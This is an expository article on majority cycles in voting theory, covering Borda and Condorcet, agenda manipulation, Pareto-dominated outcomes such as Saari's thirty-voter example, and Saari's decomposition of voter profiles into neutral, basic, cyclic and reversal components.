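# Majority cycles and inefficient collective choice: Saari's geometry of voting

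## What is a majority cycle?

A majority cycle is a chain of alternatives in which each beats the next by majority vote and the last beats the first. For example, a committee of three can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one, even though every member ranks the three alternatives consistently. The alternatives may be candidates for an office, versions of a bill or sites for a new school. Committees and legislatures commonly choose among several alternatives by voting on two at a time. When the alternatives form a cycle, a majority will prefer some other alternative to whichever one is chosen.

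The problem belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. Two French mathematicians, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, founded the modern field in the 1780s. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 showed that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting to a much wider class of rules. Cycles seem to be rare in recorded elections, but theorists disagree about what their possibility implies. Donald Saari, a mathematician who studies voting through geometry, has worked out which combinations of rankings produce cycles, and he blames them on voting on alternatives two at a time.

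### Three voters, three alternatives

A profile is a list of how many voters hold each ranking of the alternatives. The rankings are transitive: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They also contain no ties. Three alternatives allow six such rankings, and "ABC" is short for "A first, B second, C third". The smallest profile that yields a cycle has one voter for each of three rankings:

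| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | ABC |
| 2 | BCA |
| 3 | CAB |

In a pairwise majority vote two alternatives face each other, and the one that more voters prefer wins. Its margin is the votes for it minus the votes for its rival. Counting the three possible votes gives:

| Vote | Voters for the winner | Voters against | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 and 3 | 2 | A wins 2–1 | 1 |
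| B against C | 1 and 2 | 3 | B wins 2–1 | 1 |
| C against A | 2 and 3 | 1 | C wins 2–1 | 1 |

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one in pairwise majority votes. This profile has none, since A loses to C, B loses to A and C loses to B. Schwartz, in *Cycles and Social Choice*, calls every choice here unstable because whichever alternative the group picks, some majority prefers a different one.

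Schwartz points out that the same cycle can arise with any larger number of voters except four. The voters can divide into three minority factions holding these three rankings, and any two factions together make a majority. Four voters would have to split 2–1–1, which leaves C and A tied.

Even when every voter's preferences are transitive, the majority's ordering can be intransitive if different people make up the various majorities (Felsenthal 2010). Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. Only voter 1 belongs to both majorities, so transitivity requires only voter 1 to prefer A to C. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer C to A, which completes the cycle. Any two majorities in the same electorate share at least one member, but the overlap can be too small to form a majority itself. If more than half of all the voters preferred both A to B and B to C, they would also prefer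 A to C, and the cycle could not form.

This trouble does not arise with only two alternatives, which is a large part of why votes on pairs look attractive. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that with two alternatives, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four modest conditions. As Miller (2015) restates them in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, the rule treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, never counts a vote for an alternative against it, and produces a tie only when a change in any single vote would break it. Given this result, it is natural to hope that majority rule could also handle five or ten alternatives, a pair at a time.

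### Borda and Condorcet

Borda criticized plurality voting, in which each elector names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. His example in *On elections by ballot* has 21 electors. One ranks the candidates ABC, seven ACB, seven BCA and six CBA. A wins the plurality vote with 8 votes, against 7 for B and 6 for C. Yet 13 of the 21 electors prefer both B and C to A. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

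As a remedy, Borda asked electors to rank all the candidates and assigned points to each place. A rule that gives points according to an alternative's place on each ballot is a positional rule. Plurality voting is also a positional rule, with 1 point for first place and 0 for the rest. The Borda count is the positional rule with equal steps between places, such as 2, 1, 0 for three alternatives. Borda defended the equal steps by arguing that a ballot of ABC doesn't show whether the voter places B nearer to A or to C. With these points C scores 26, B 21 and A 16, which reverses the plurality order.

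He also noticed that the same scores come from pairwise votes. A voter who ranks C first gives C two points, and would also vote for C in two pairwise contests. A second-place ranking gives one point and one pairwise vote, and a last-place ranking gives neither. An alternative's Borda score is therefore the total number of votes it would receive across all its pairwise contests. C beats both A and B by 13–8, so its Borda score is 13 + 13 = 26.

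Condorcet started from the same complaint about plurality voting but used the pairwise votes differently. Barnett explains in *The French Connection* that Borda added up the votes, while Condorcet used each tally to decide which of the two candidates had won and then, in the ordinary case, set the numbers aside. The two methods can pick different winners. In a five-voter example from Schwartz, three voters rank the alternatives ABC and two rank them BCA. A is the Condorcet winner, beating both B and C by 3–2, but B wins the Borda count with 7 points to A's 6.

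Looking only at who wins each pair, Condorcet ran into cycles. His first example, which Barnett translates, has 60 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 23 | ABC |
| 17 | BCA |
| 2 | BAC |
| 10 | CAB |
| 8 | CBA |

A beats B by 33–27, B beats C by 42–18, and C beats A by 35–25. This profile is less tidy than the one with three voters because it contains five of the six rankings and has margins of 6, 24 and 10. The cycle has the same explanation, though. Only the 23 ABC voters out of 60 prefer both A to B and B to C, which is well short of a majority.

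Condorcet called such a set of results contradictory and took it as a sign of uncertainty in the voters' opinions. He thought of votes as judgments about which candidate was really better, each with some chance of being right, so a large majority was better evidence than a small one. He advised accepting the majority verdicts in order of size, starting with the largest, and stopping as soon as they settled a winner. For the 60 voters, that means accepting that B is better than C (42 votes) and that C is better than A (35 votes), and ignoring the weaker verdict for A over B, so B wins. His text was unclear about how the procedure should work with more than three candidates, and scholars have argued about it since.

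The dates of Borda's memoir are a little unreliable. It appeared in the Paris Academy of Sciences' volume for 1781, with a footnote saying that he had presented its ideas on 16 June 1770. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, reports that no historian has found any archival trace of that presentation. The Academy's minutes record that Condorcet announced his book on 14 July 1784 and that Borda read his memoir a week later. Condorcet, who edited the Academy's publications, then added the memoir to the volume for 1781, which was still in press. His own *Essai* followed in 1785. Both men had medieval forerunners in Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, whose work on church elections had been forgotten.

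### Which margins are possible

Even when every voter's preferences are consistent, almost any pattern of pairwise results can occur. The only general restriction is that the margins in a profile are either all odd or all even. If k of n voters prefer A to B, the margin of A over B is k − (n − k), or 2k − n, which is odd when n is odd and even when n is even. The margins are all 1 in the three-voter example, and 6, 24 and 10 in Condorcet's.

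Conversely, for any choice of winner and margin for every pair of alternatives, some profile of transitive rankings produces exactly those results, as long as the margins are all odd or all even (a tie is a margin of zero, which is even). Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, credits this theorem to Debord (1987). David McGarvey had proved a simpler version in 1953, which covers who beats whom but not the size of the margins.

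The proof shows how to construct the voters. To make A beat B by 2 while every other pair ties, take two voters. The first ranks A first, B second, and the remaining alternatives below them in some order. The second ranks those remaining alternatives at the top, in reverse order, followed by A and then B. Both prefer A to B, and they disagree about every other pair, so those pairs tie. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) calls two such ballots a "McGarvey pair". Adding enough McGarvey pairs for each pair of alternatives in turn produces any set of even margins. For odd margins, start with a single voter who has any ranking. The differences between the target margins and that voter's margins are all even, so McGarvey pairs can supply them.

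For a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2, McGarvey's construction uses three pairs of voters: ABC with CAB, BCA with ABC, and CAB with BCA. Together, these six voters form two copies of the three-voter profile. The construction uses m(m − 1) voters for m alternatives, which is more than necessary. According to Miller, Stearns showed in 1959 that m + 2 voters are enough to reproduce any pattern of wins and losses.

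So A can beat B by 1 vote, B beat C by 1,001 and C beat A by 57 even when every voter's ranking is consistent. The theorem holds only if the number of voters is not fixed in advance. Three voters, for example, cannot produce a cycle in which every margin is 3, because each voter would then need a cyclic ranking.

### Arbitrary results and inefficient results

Critics of majority voting make two complaints about cycles, that the result is arbitrary and that it is inefficient. These complaints are easy to confuse.

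Arbitrariness comes from the agenda, a fixed order of pairwise votes in which each winner meets the next alternative. Duncan Black, who revived the theory of committees in the 1940s, regarded this as ordinary committee procedure. Suppose that voters are sincere, meaning that at each vote they back the alternative they prefer. The three-voter committee then has three possible agendas:

| Agenda | First vote | Second vote | Final result |
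|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, then C | A wins | C beats A | C |
| B against C, then A | B wins | A beats B | A |
| C against A, then B | C wins | B beats C | B |

The alternative that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can make any of the three win without changing anyone's vote. The members may not notice, because an agenda for three alternatives has only two votes, and revealing the cycle takes all three pairwise votes. When there is a Condorcet winner, nobody has this power through the agenda, because that alternative beats every other and so wins under every order. Here, a result is arbitrary when it depends on the order of the votes.

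Even when the result is arbitrary, one alternative may have a stronger claim to win than the others. Schwartz warns that the symmetry of the three-voter example might suggest that it makes no difference which alternative wins. Condorcet's 60 voters form the same cycle, so the same three agendas lead to the same three results. But there is a case for B, because both Condorcet's own rule and the Borda count select it. B gets 69 Borda points, against 58 for A and 53 for C. Some agendas still make A or C win, because the size of a majority doesn't affect the outcome of a vote.

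A result is inefficient when it is Pareto-dominated, meaning there is another available alternative that every voter prefers. The term is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used the idea to judge allocations of goods. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, every voter ranks B above D. This is a reason to think D should not win, but it does not show that B should.

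In the three-voter example, all three possible results are arbitrary, but none is inefficient. For an alternative to be Pareto-dominated, all three voters would have to prefer some other alternative to it. This can't happen here because voter 1 ranks A first, voter 2 ranks B first, and voter 3 ranks C first.

The two complaints also differ in how hard they are to defend. Suppose the agenda has led to C, and somebody proposes B instead. Voter 1 would move up from a third choice to a second, and voter 2 from a second choice to a first, but voter 3 would fall from a first choice to a last. Anyone who says C was the wrong result has to weigh two small gains against one larger loss, and the rankings alone provide no way to do that. A defender of majority rule can reply that somebody had to lose, and that the order of voting is no worse a tie-breaker than drawing lots. That reply fails when the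 result is inefficient, because there is another alternative that every voter prefers. Miller shows that sincere majority votes can lead to an inefficient result with only three voters and four alternatives.

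## How can majority votes end in a result that every voter thinks worse?

Each vote in an agenda moves the group to an alternative that a majority prefers, but different people can make up the majority each time. A voter may gain a little from two of the votes and lose much more from a third. If every voter has such a loss in one of the votes, the group can finish with an alternative that all its members rank below one the group rejected earlier.

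### Thirty voters and six candidates

Saari (2022), in *Selecting a voting method*, gives an example with 30 voters, who fall into three groups of ten:

| Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | Barb | Connie | Deanna | Elaine | Fred |
| 2 | Barb | Connie | Deanna | Elaine | Fred | Ann |
| 3 | Connie | Deanna | Elaine | Fred | Ann | Barb |

Every voter ranks Connie above Deanna, Deanna above Elaine, and Elaine above Fred. Fred looks like a hopeless candidate, since all 30 voters prefer the same three rivals to him. Now suppose that Deanna meets Elaine first, and that the winner of each vote then meets Connie, Barb, Ann and Fred in turn. With sincere voting, the results are:

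| Vote | Groups voting for the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deanna against Elaine | 1, 2 and 3 | Deanna wins 30–0 |
| Deanna against Connie | 1, 2 and 3 | Connie wins 30–0 |
| Connie against Barb | 1 and 2 | Barb wins 20–10 |
| Barb against Ann | 1 and 3 | Ann wins 20–10 |
| Ann against Fred | 2 and 3 | Fred wins 20–10 |

Fred beats Ann in the final round with two-thirds of the vote, which Saari calls a landslide. Ann is the only candidate he can beat. He would have lost 30–0 to Connie, Deanna or Elaine, but he never faces any of them. Connie can beat everyone except Barb, but she meets Barb third and loses.

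The damage happens in the last three votes. This table shows where each group ranks the leading candidate after Connie's victory and after each later vote:

| Group | Connie | Barb | Ann | Fred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | 6th |
| 2 | 2nd | 1st | 6th | 5th |
| 3 | 1st | 6th | 5th | 4th |

Over the three votes, each group moves up one place in its own ranking twice and falls five places once, so it ends up three places lower than it was with Connie. A different group loses each time. One could defend any single vote by saying that somebody had to lose, but that doesn't justify the three together, because they leave every group worse off.

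Saari blames the isolation of each vote. The contest between Connie and Barb depends only on how voters rank those two, and takes no account of how either would do against Fred. (The Borda count, which draws on every pair, puts Connie first with 120 points and Fred last with 30.)

The result also depends on a rule that defeated candidates cannot be proposed again. If someone could propose Connie again after Fred's victory, she would beat him 30–0. But then someone else could propose Barb again, and the same three votes could repeat forever.

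### The smallest example

Deanna and Elaine make Fred's victory look worse, but he could win without them. Remove them, keep one voter from each group, and call the remaining candidates A, B, C and D. This leaves three voters with the rankings ABCD, BCDA and CDAB:

| Vote | Voters for the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C against B | 1 and 2 | B wins 2–1 |
| B against A | 1 and 3 | A wins 2–1 |
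| A against D | 2 and 3 | D wins 2–1 |

D wins, although all three voters prefer C. This is Miller's example of an inefficient result. Brams and Fishburn's *Voting Procedures* (2002) uses the same three rankings, with different letters and 13 voters, and calls the outcome the "dominated candidate paradox". The paradox comes from Fishburn's *Paradoxes of Voting* (1974). Fishburn also ran simulations with randomly generated rankings, which suggested that the more extreme forms of this and four other voting paradoxes are very unlikely in practice.

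The example could include a hundred more candidates whom every voter places between C and D. If they enter before B, A and D, C beats all of them, and the same three votes then elect D by the same 2–1 majorities. Every voter now prefers 101 other candidates to the winner.

The example needs at least three voters. With two, a majority means both of them, so if A beats B and B beats C, both voters also prefer A to C and no cycle can form. The next two proofs show why this matters and why the example needs four alternatives.

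### Why an inefficient result requires a cycle

Suppose that sincere voters follow an agenda, that no vote ends in a tie, and that W wins although every voter prefers X. Under an agenda, every alternative except the winner loses exactly one vote, so X must have lost one. It can't have lost to W, because every voter would have backed X, so it lost to some other alternative, Y.

Y did not win either, so it lost a later vote, either to W or to another alternative that itself lost later. The number of votes is limited, and W is the only alternative that never loses, so this chain of defeats must end at W. W therefore beats an alternative that beats another, and so on down to X. Since everyone prefers X to W, X would beat W, which completes a cycle.

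In Saari's example, Connie lost to Barb, Barb lost to Ann, and Ann lost to Fred. Connie would beat Fred 30–0, so these four candidates form a cycle.

So if a profile contains no cycle, sincere voting on pairs cannot lead to an inefficient result, whatever the agenda. But not every cycle makes an inefficient result possible. In the three-voter cycle among A, B and C, every result was arbitrary but none was inefficient.

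The proof only works if an alternative can drop out solely by losing a pairwise vote. That is not true of the successive procedure, which Miller says is common in continental European parliaments. There the members consider proposals one at a time. On one definition of sincere voting, they accept the first proposal that a majority prefers to everything still to come. Suppose three voters hold the rankings BADC, CADB and ADBC, and the proposals come up in the order A, B, C, D:

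- A fails 2–1, because only voter 3 prefers it to everything else.
- B fails 2–1, because only voter 1 prefers it to both C and D.
- C fails 2–1 against D, so D is the result.

All three voters prefer A to D, and this time there is no majority cycle. A is the Condorcet winner, followed by D, B and C in majority order. A still loses because it has to beat all its rivals at once, and the two voters who reject it do so in favor of different alternatives.

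The successive procedure is also at least as open to control through the order of voting as pairwise voting is. According to *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025), Black and Miller showed that if an alternative can win under some agenda of pairwise votes, it can also win under some order of the successive procedure.

### Why three alternatives are not enough

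A cycle of k alternatives has k links, each a result such as "A beats B". A voter who ranks A above B supports that link. No voter with consistent preferences can support every link, because that would mean ranking an alternative above itself. So each voter supports at most k − 1 links, and n voters together cast at most n(k − 1) votes in support of the cycle's links.

An inefficient result needs a cycle with one unanimous link, the preference for X over W. That link takes n of the votes. The other k − 1 links must share what is left, which is at most n(k − 1) − n = n(k − 2). On average, then, the share of voters supporting each of these links is at most

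(k − 2)/(k − 1).

For k = 3 this limit is one half. Both of the other links would need more than half the voters, so the cycle is impossible and three alternatives can't produce an inefficient result. For k = 4 the limit is two-thirds, so majorities are possible. The example with A, B, C and D reaches that limit exactly.

The case of three alternatives also has a more direct explanation. Suppose everyone prefers X to W, and a majority prefers W to Y. Everyone in that majority must then prefer X to Y, so Y could not have eliminated X.

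Ties are an exception. Suppose there are only two voters and three alternatives, and one voter ranks them XWY while the other ranks them YXW. Both prefer X to W, but X ties with Y and Y ties with W. If the chair breaks the first tie for Y and the second for W, W wins.

As the number of alternatives grows, the limit rises towards 100%:

| Alternatives in the cycle | Limit on the average support for the other links | Voters in an example that reaches it | Result of each vote |
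|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 | 1–1 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 3 | 2–1 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 4 | 3–1 |
| 6 | 4/5 | 5 | 4–1 |
| 11 | 9/10 | 10 | 9–1 |
| 101 | 99/100 | 100 | 99–1 |

To build these examples, we start with any ranking and keep moving the top alternative to the bottom until we have as many rankings as alternatives. Each ranking except the last goes to one voter. If we start with ABCD, the ranking left out is DABC. It is the only one that puts D above C, so all three voters prefer C to D.

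Suppose a committee of ten members has eleven proposals and votes on each new one against the current one. The new proposal wins every vote 9–1. Each member is in the majority nine times, and each time the outcome moves up one place in that member's ranking. In the one vote the member loses, it falls ten places. All ten members therefore end up with a proposal they rank one place below the first one on the agenda. The result would be the same if a new proposal needed 90% of the vote to replace the current one.

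Large majorities don't prevent ordinary cycles either. If no link has to be unanimous, the same count allows the majorities on the links to average up to (k − 1)/k, and the full set of rotated rankings reaches that average. MacIver (2017), in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, concludes that no supermajority rule prevents cycles in general, because the majority required keeps rising with the number of candidates. Only unanimity would prevent cycles for any number of candidates.

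Fred's election fits the same arithmetic. The five winners on his agenda received 30, 30, 20, 20 and 20 of the 30 votes, an average of 24. That is four-fifths of the vote, the highest average possible in a cycle of six candidates with a unanimous link.

### How the agenda setter chooses a winner

In the three-voter cycle, the agenda setter could make any alternative win. Miller shows that, in general, when there is no Condorcet winner, the possible winners are the members of the "top cycle", the smallest set of alternatives whose members each beat every alternative outside it.

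To make a particular member of the top cycle win, the agenda setter looks for an ordering of the set that starts with that alternative and in which each alternative beats the next. The setter then introduces the alternatives in reverse order, so that each newcomer beats the current leader and the favored alternative enters last.

In Saari's example, all six candidates belong to the top cycle. Fred beats Ann, Ann beats Barb, Barb beats Connie, Connie beats Deanna, Deanna beats Elaine, and Elaine beats Fred. The setter can therefore elect anyone by starting at a different point in this circle:

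| Winner | Order of entry | Last vote | Candidates whom all 30 voters prefer to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Fred, Elaine, Deanna, Connie, Barb, Ann | 20–10 | None |
| Barb | Ann, Fred, Elaine, Deanna, Connie, Barb | 20–10 | None |
| Connie | Barb, Ann, Fred, Elaine, Deanna, Connie | 30–0 | None |
| Deanna | Connie, Barb, Ann, Fred, Elaine, Deanna | 30–0 | Connie |
| Elaine | Deanna, Connie, Barb, Ann, Fred, Elaine | 30–0 | Connie, Deanna |
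| Fred | Elaine, Deanna, Connie, Barb, Ann, Fred | 20–10 | Connie, Deanna, Elaine |

Even a unanimous final vote doesn't mean the result is good. Elaine wins hers 30–0 because her opponent is Fred, but every voter prefers both Connie and Deanna to her. Ann and Barb win by smaller majorities, but the voters don't unanimously prefer any other candidate to either of them.

Other agendas also work. Swapping the first two candidates makes no difference, so six candidates allow 360 different agendas. Barb wins under 168 of them, Connie under 72, Ann under 60, Deanna under 30, Elaine under 18 and Fred under 12. Fred wins whenever Ann enters fifth and he enters sixth. The order of the other four doesn't matter, because Barb beats Connie, Deanna and Elaine.

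If the voters drew lots for the order, they would get an inefficient result one time in six, and Fred one time in thirty. In the smaller example, D wins under only one of the twelve agendas. So an inefficient result is possible in both examples, but most agendas don't produce one.

An agenda setter from any of the groups would also have no reason to arrange a victory for Fred, whom all three groups rank below Connie. A setter from group 1 can make Ann win, one from group 2 can make Barb win, and one from group 3 can make Connie win. Since a voter's first choice is never Pareto-dominated, a well-informed setter who can get any result and shares a voter's ranking will choose an efficient one. The choice would still be arbitrary, because a setter from another group would choose differently. Inefficient results are more likely to come from an outsider with other aims, a setter who doesn't know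 the rankings, or a voting order fixed for some unrelated reason.

The agenda setter's power disappears if there is a Condorcet winner. It also depends on sincere voting, since voters who look ahead may vote differently at the early stages. Without a Condorcet winner, neither of the first two candidates to enter can win, because one of them would have to beat all the others. Miller adds that entering late generally helps a candidate, but that entering last does not guarantee victory. For example, if Barb entered second to last and Fred entered last, Barb would beat the current leader, unless it was Ann, and then beat Fred 20–10.

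As in the three-voter example, the voters may not notice the cycle, because their agenda covers only five of the 15 possible pairs. The results of Fred's election are consistent with a majority ranking of Fred, Ann, Barb, Connie, Deanna, Elaine. Anyone reading the minutes could reasonably conclude that Fred is the Condorcet winner, but he would lose to four of his five rivals.

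## Which combinations of voters' rankings produce a cycle?

In the three-voter committee and in Fred's election, the voters' rankings are rotations of one another. Condorcet's 60 voters produced a cycle with a less orderly mix. *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (Saari 1999) identifies exactly which profiles of three alternatives produce a cycle. It splits every profile into four components, only one of which pushes the pairwise results towards a cycle. The cycle appears when that component is large enough compared with one of the others.

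### The representation triangle

Saari lists the six rankings in an order that swaps two neighboring alternatives at each step:

| Type | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |

A profile is then a list of six numbers. For example, (14, 3, 11, 0, 11, 3) has 14 voters with the ranking ABC, 3 with ACB, 11 with CAB, none with CBA, 11 with BCA and 3 with BAC, which makes 42 in all.

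Saari pictures a profile on an equilateral triangle with A at the bottom left, B at the bottom right and C at the top. Each point in the triangle stands for a ranking, in which alternatives with closer corners rank higher. Three lines, each from a corner to the middle of the opposite side, mark the ties. They cut the triangle into six regions, one for each ranking without ties. Type 1 lies along the bottom edge next to A, and the other types follow clockwise. Saari writes the number of voters of each type in its region and calls the result the representation triangle.

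The vertical line separates the points closer to A from those closer to B. Everyone who prefers A to B is therefore on its left, and adding up the three numbers there gives A's votes against B. The other two lines work in the same way:

| Vote | Types in favor | Types against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | A wins 28–14 |
| B against C | 5, 6, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | B wins 28–14 |
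| C against A | 3, 4, 5 | 6, 1, 2 | C wins 22–20 |

These 42 voters have a majority cycle. The triangle shows why. Regions directly opposite each other hold reversed rankings, such as ABC and CBA, and every dividing line puts them on different sides. One ABC voter and one CBA voter therefore cancel in all three votes, and only the surplus of each ranking over its reverse matters. Here ABC has a surplus of 14 over CBA, CAB has 8 over BAC, and BCA has 8 over ACB. The margins are:

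- A over B: 14 + 8 − 8 = 14, because the BCA voters disagree.
- B over C: 14 + 8 − 8 = 14, because the CAB voters disagree.
- C over A: 8 + 8 − 14 = 2, because the ABC voters disagree.

This gives a complete test for three alternatives. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A exactly when the cancelling leaves a surplus of voters with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and each surplus is smaller than the other two combined. The opposite cycle requires the same of ACB, CBA and BAC. Condorcet's 60 voters produce the first cycle, with surpluses of 15, 17 and 8.

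The test also explains why Duncan Black's well-known condition of single-peaked preferences prevents cycles. With three alternatives, the condition means that some alternative, say A, is never ranked last. Then no voter holds BCA or CBA, so neither ranking can have a surplus over its reverse. Each of the two possible cycles needs such a surplus for one of these rankings, so neither cycle can occur.

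### The four components

Saari's decomposition leads to the same condition, but it also shows how a cycle relates to the results of other voting rules. He builds every profile out of these vectors:

| Component | Vector | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Basic | for A | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Basic | for B | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
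| Basic | for C | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cyclic | – | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Reversal | for A | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Reversal | for B | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversal | for C | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The neutral vector, which Saari calls the kernel, adds one voter to every ranking. The basic vector for A adds one voter to each ranking that puts A first and removes one from each ranking that puts A last. The cyclic vector adds one voter each to ABC, CAB and BCA and removes one from the reverse of each. The reversal vector for A adds one voter to each ranking that puts A first or last and removes two from each ranking that puts A in the middle.

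Except for the neutral vector, the entries of each of these vectors add up to zero, so each describes a change to a profile. A profile can't have a negative number of voters, but adding enough neutral vectors makes every entry at least zero. For example, the cyclic vector plus the neutral vector gives two voters each for ABC, CAB and BCA, which is two copies of the three-voter profile.

The three basic vectors add up to zero, so any two of them determine the third, and the basic component has two dimensions. The same is true of the reversal component. The neutral and cyclic components have one dimension each, so the four components together have six dimensions, which is enough to describe any profile. The components are also orthogonal, which means that if we multiply vectors from two different components entry by entry and add up the results, we always get zero. We can therefore measure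 each component of a profile without knowing the others.

### Which votes each component affects

Equal numbers of voters in opposite regions of the triangle cancel out in pairwise votes. The neutral and reversal vectors have the same number in opposite regions, so they don't change any margin, but the basic and cyclic vectors change margins because their numbers in opposite regions have opposite signs.

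The basic vector for A raises A's margins over B and C by 4 each and doesn't change the margin between B and C. If the three basic vectors have coefficients a, b and c, the margins are 4(a − b) for A over B, 4(b − c) for B over C, and 4(a − c) for A over C. The first two margins add up to the third, a property Saari calls additive transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, A must then beat C by a larger margin than either, so the basic component cannot produce a cycle. The cyclic vector adds 2 to each of the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A, so by itself it produces a cycle.

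For positional rules, let a first place be worth 1 point, a second place s points and a last place nothing. Plurality voting has s = 0, and the Borda count has s = ½. With n voters, an alternative's score is

n/2 + ½ (first places − last places) + (s − ½) (second places).

The basic component changes the difference between first and last places but not the number of second places. The reversal component does the opposite. The cyclic component changes neither, because it adds and removes equal numbers of voters who put each alternative in each place. In the Borda count, the factor s − ½ is zero, so the reversal component drops out too:

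| Component | Pairwise votes | Borda count | Other positional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Ties | Tie | Tie |
| Basic | A consistent ranking | The same ranking | The same ranking |
| Cyclic | A cycle | Tie | Tie |
| Reversal | Ties | Tie | A ranking that depends on the rule |

An example from Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, shows how the reversal component can change the winner under some voting rules. He starts with a single CBA voter, then adds two pairs of voters who rank the alternatives ACB and BCA, and three pairs who rank them ABC and CBA. In pairwise votes each pair cancels, so the single voter decides every result by 6–5. The Borda count also ranks the alternatives CBA. But A wins the plurality vote with 5 first places out of 11, and B wins if everyone votes for two alternatives. If a first place earns 1 point, a second place s and a last place 0, an ABC voter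 and a CBA voter together give A and C 1 point each and B 2s points, so they produce a tie only when s = ½.

Adding two more voters for each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB gives every alternative the same number of extra points under any positional rule, so A, B and C still win under the same three rules as before. But the pairwise votes now form a cycle, in which A beats B 9–8, B beats C 9–8, and C beats A 10–7. Majority cycles and disagreement among positional rules therefore have separate causes, and a profile can have either without the other.

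### Splitting the 42-voter profile

To find the cyclic coefficient of (14, 3, 11, 0, 11, 3), project the profile onto the cyclic vector: multiply the two entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by 6, which is the sum of the squares of the vector's entries. This gives

(14 − 3 + 11 − 0 + 11 − 3) / 6 = 30/6 = 5.

The neutral coefficient is the average number of voters per type, 42/6 = 7.

For the basic coefficients, multiplying the profile by the basic vector for A gives the number of voters who rank A first minus the number who rank A last. That is 17 − 11 = 6 for A, 14 − 14 = 0 for B, and 11 − 17 = −6 for C. We again divide by 6, this time because the three basic vectors overlap, and get 1, 0 and −1. Since these vectors add up to zero, adding 1 to all three coefficients changes nothing, so we can write them more conveniently as 2, 1 and 0. The components add up to the original profile:

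| Component | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (7) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Basic (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Cyclic (5) | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Reversal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 3 |

The margins split in the same way:

| Margin | From the basic component | From the cyclic component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
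| A over B | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| B over C | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| C over A | −8 | 10 | 2 |

On the basic component alone, A would beat C by 8. The cyclic component shifts the margin by 10 in C's favor, so C wins by 2. This shift doesn't affect the Borda count, which ranks the alternatives ABC, with 48, 42 and 36 points. There is no reversal component, so plurality voting gives the same order, with 17, 14 and 11 votes.

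We can find the cyclic component from the margins alone. The basic component's margins sum to zero around the cycle, so the average of the three margins is the cyclic share of each. Here that average is (14 + 14 + 2)/3 = 10. For Condorcet's 60 voters, it is (6 + 24 + 10)/3, or about 13.3. Subtracting 13.3 from A's margin of 6 over B leaves a basic margin of about 7.3 for B over A. Doing the same for the other two pairs gives the full basic ranking, BAC, which is also the Borda ranking.

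### How large must the cyclic component be?

Suppose that the Borda ranking is ABC. The basic coefficients are then a, b and 0, with a greater than b and b greater than 0. Let γ be the cyclic coefficient. The margins are:

- A over B: 4(a − b) + 2γ
- B over C: 4b + 2γ
- C over A: 2γ − 4a

Saari's exact condition is that the pairwise votes form a cycle if and only if γ is greater than 2a or less than both −2(a − b) and −2b. In the first case, all three pairwise margins are positive, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The threshold is 2a because the third margin is the last to become positive as γ increases. In the second case, all three margins are negative and the cycle is reversed.

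In the 42-voter profile, the limits are 4 and −2, and γ is 5. If γ were 3, A would beat both B and C, and the results would show no sign of a cyclic component. Saari also gives an example with the same basic coefficients but with γ = −3, below the lower limit. In that profile, (3, 8, 0, 5, 0, 8), B beats A by 13–11, A beats C by 19–5, and C beats B by 13–11.

The two limits differ because the cycles reverse different results. The first cycle has to reverse A's win over C, which has the largest basic margin. The second has to reverse A's win over B and B's win over C, whose basic margins are each smaller because they add up to A's margin over C. So a cycle that runs against the Borda ranking needs a smaller cyclic component than one that runs with it.

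Most profiles have some cyclic component, even unanimous ones. If a single voter ranks the alternatives ABC, the basic coefficients are 1/3, 1/6 and 0, and γ is 1/6, well below the 2/3 it must exceed to produce a cycle. The basic component gives A twice as large a margin over C as over B, and the cyclic component makes both margins equal to one vote.

A cyclic component too small to produce a cycle can still change who wins. Take the basic coefficients 5/3, 4/3 and 0, which put A only slightly ahead of B. Leaving out the exact ties, the pairwise results depend on γ as follows:

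| γ | Pairwise results |
|---|---|
| Above 10/3 | Cycle: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Between −2/3 and 10/3 | Ranking ABC |
| Between −8/3 and −2/3 | Ranking BAC |
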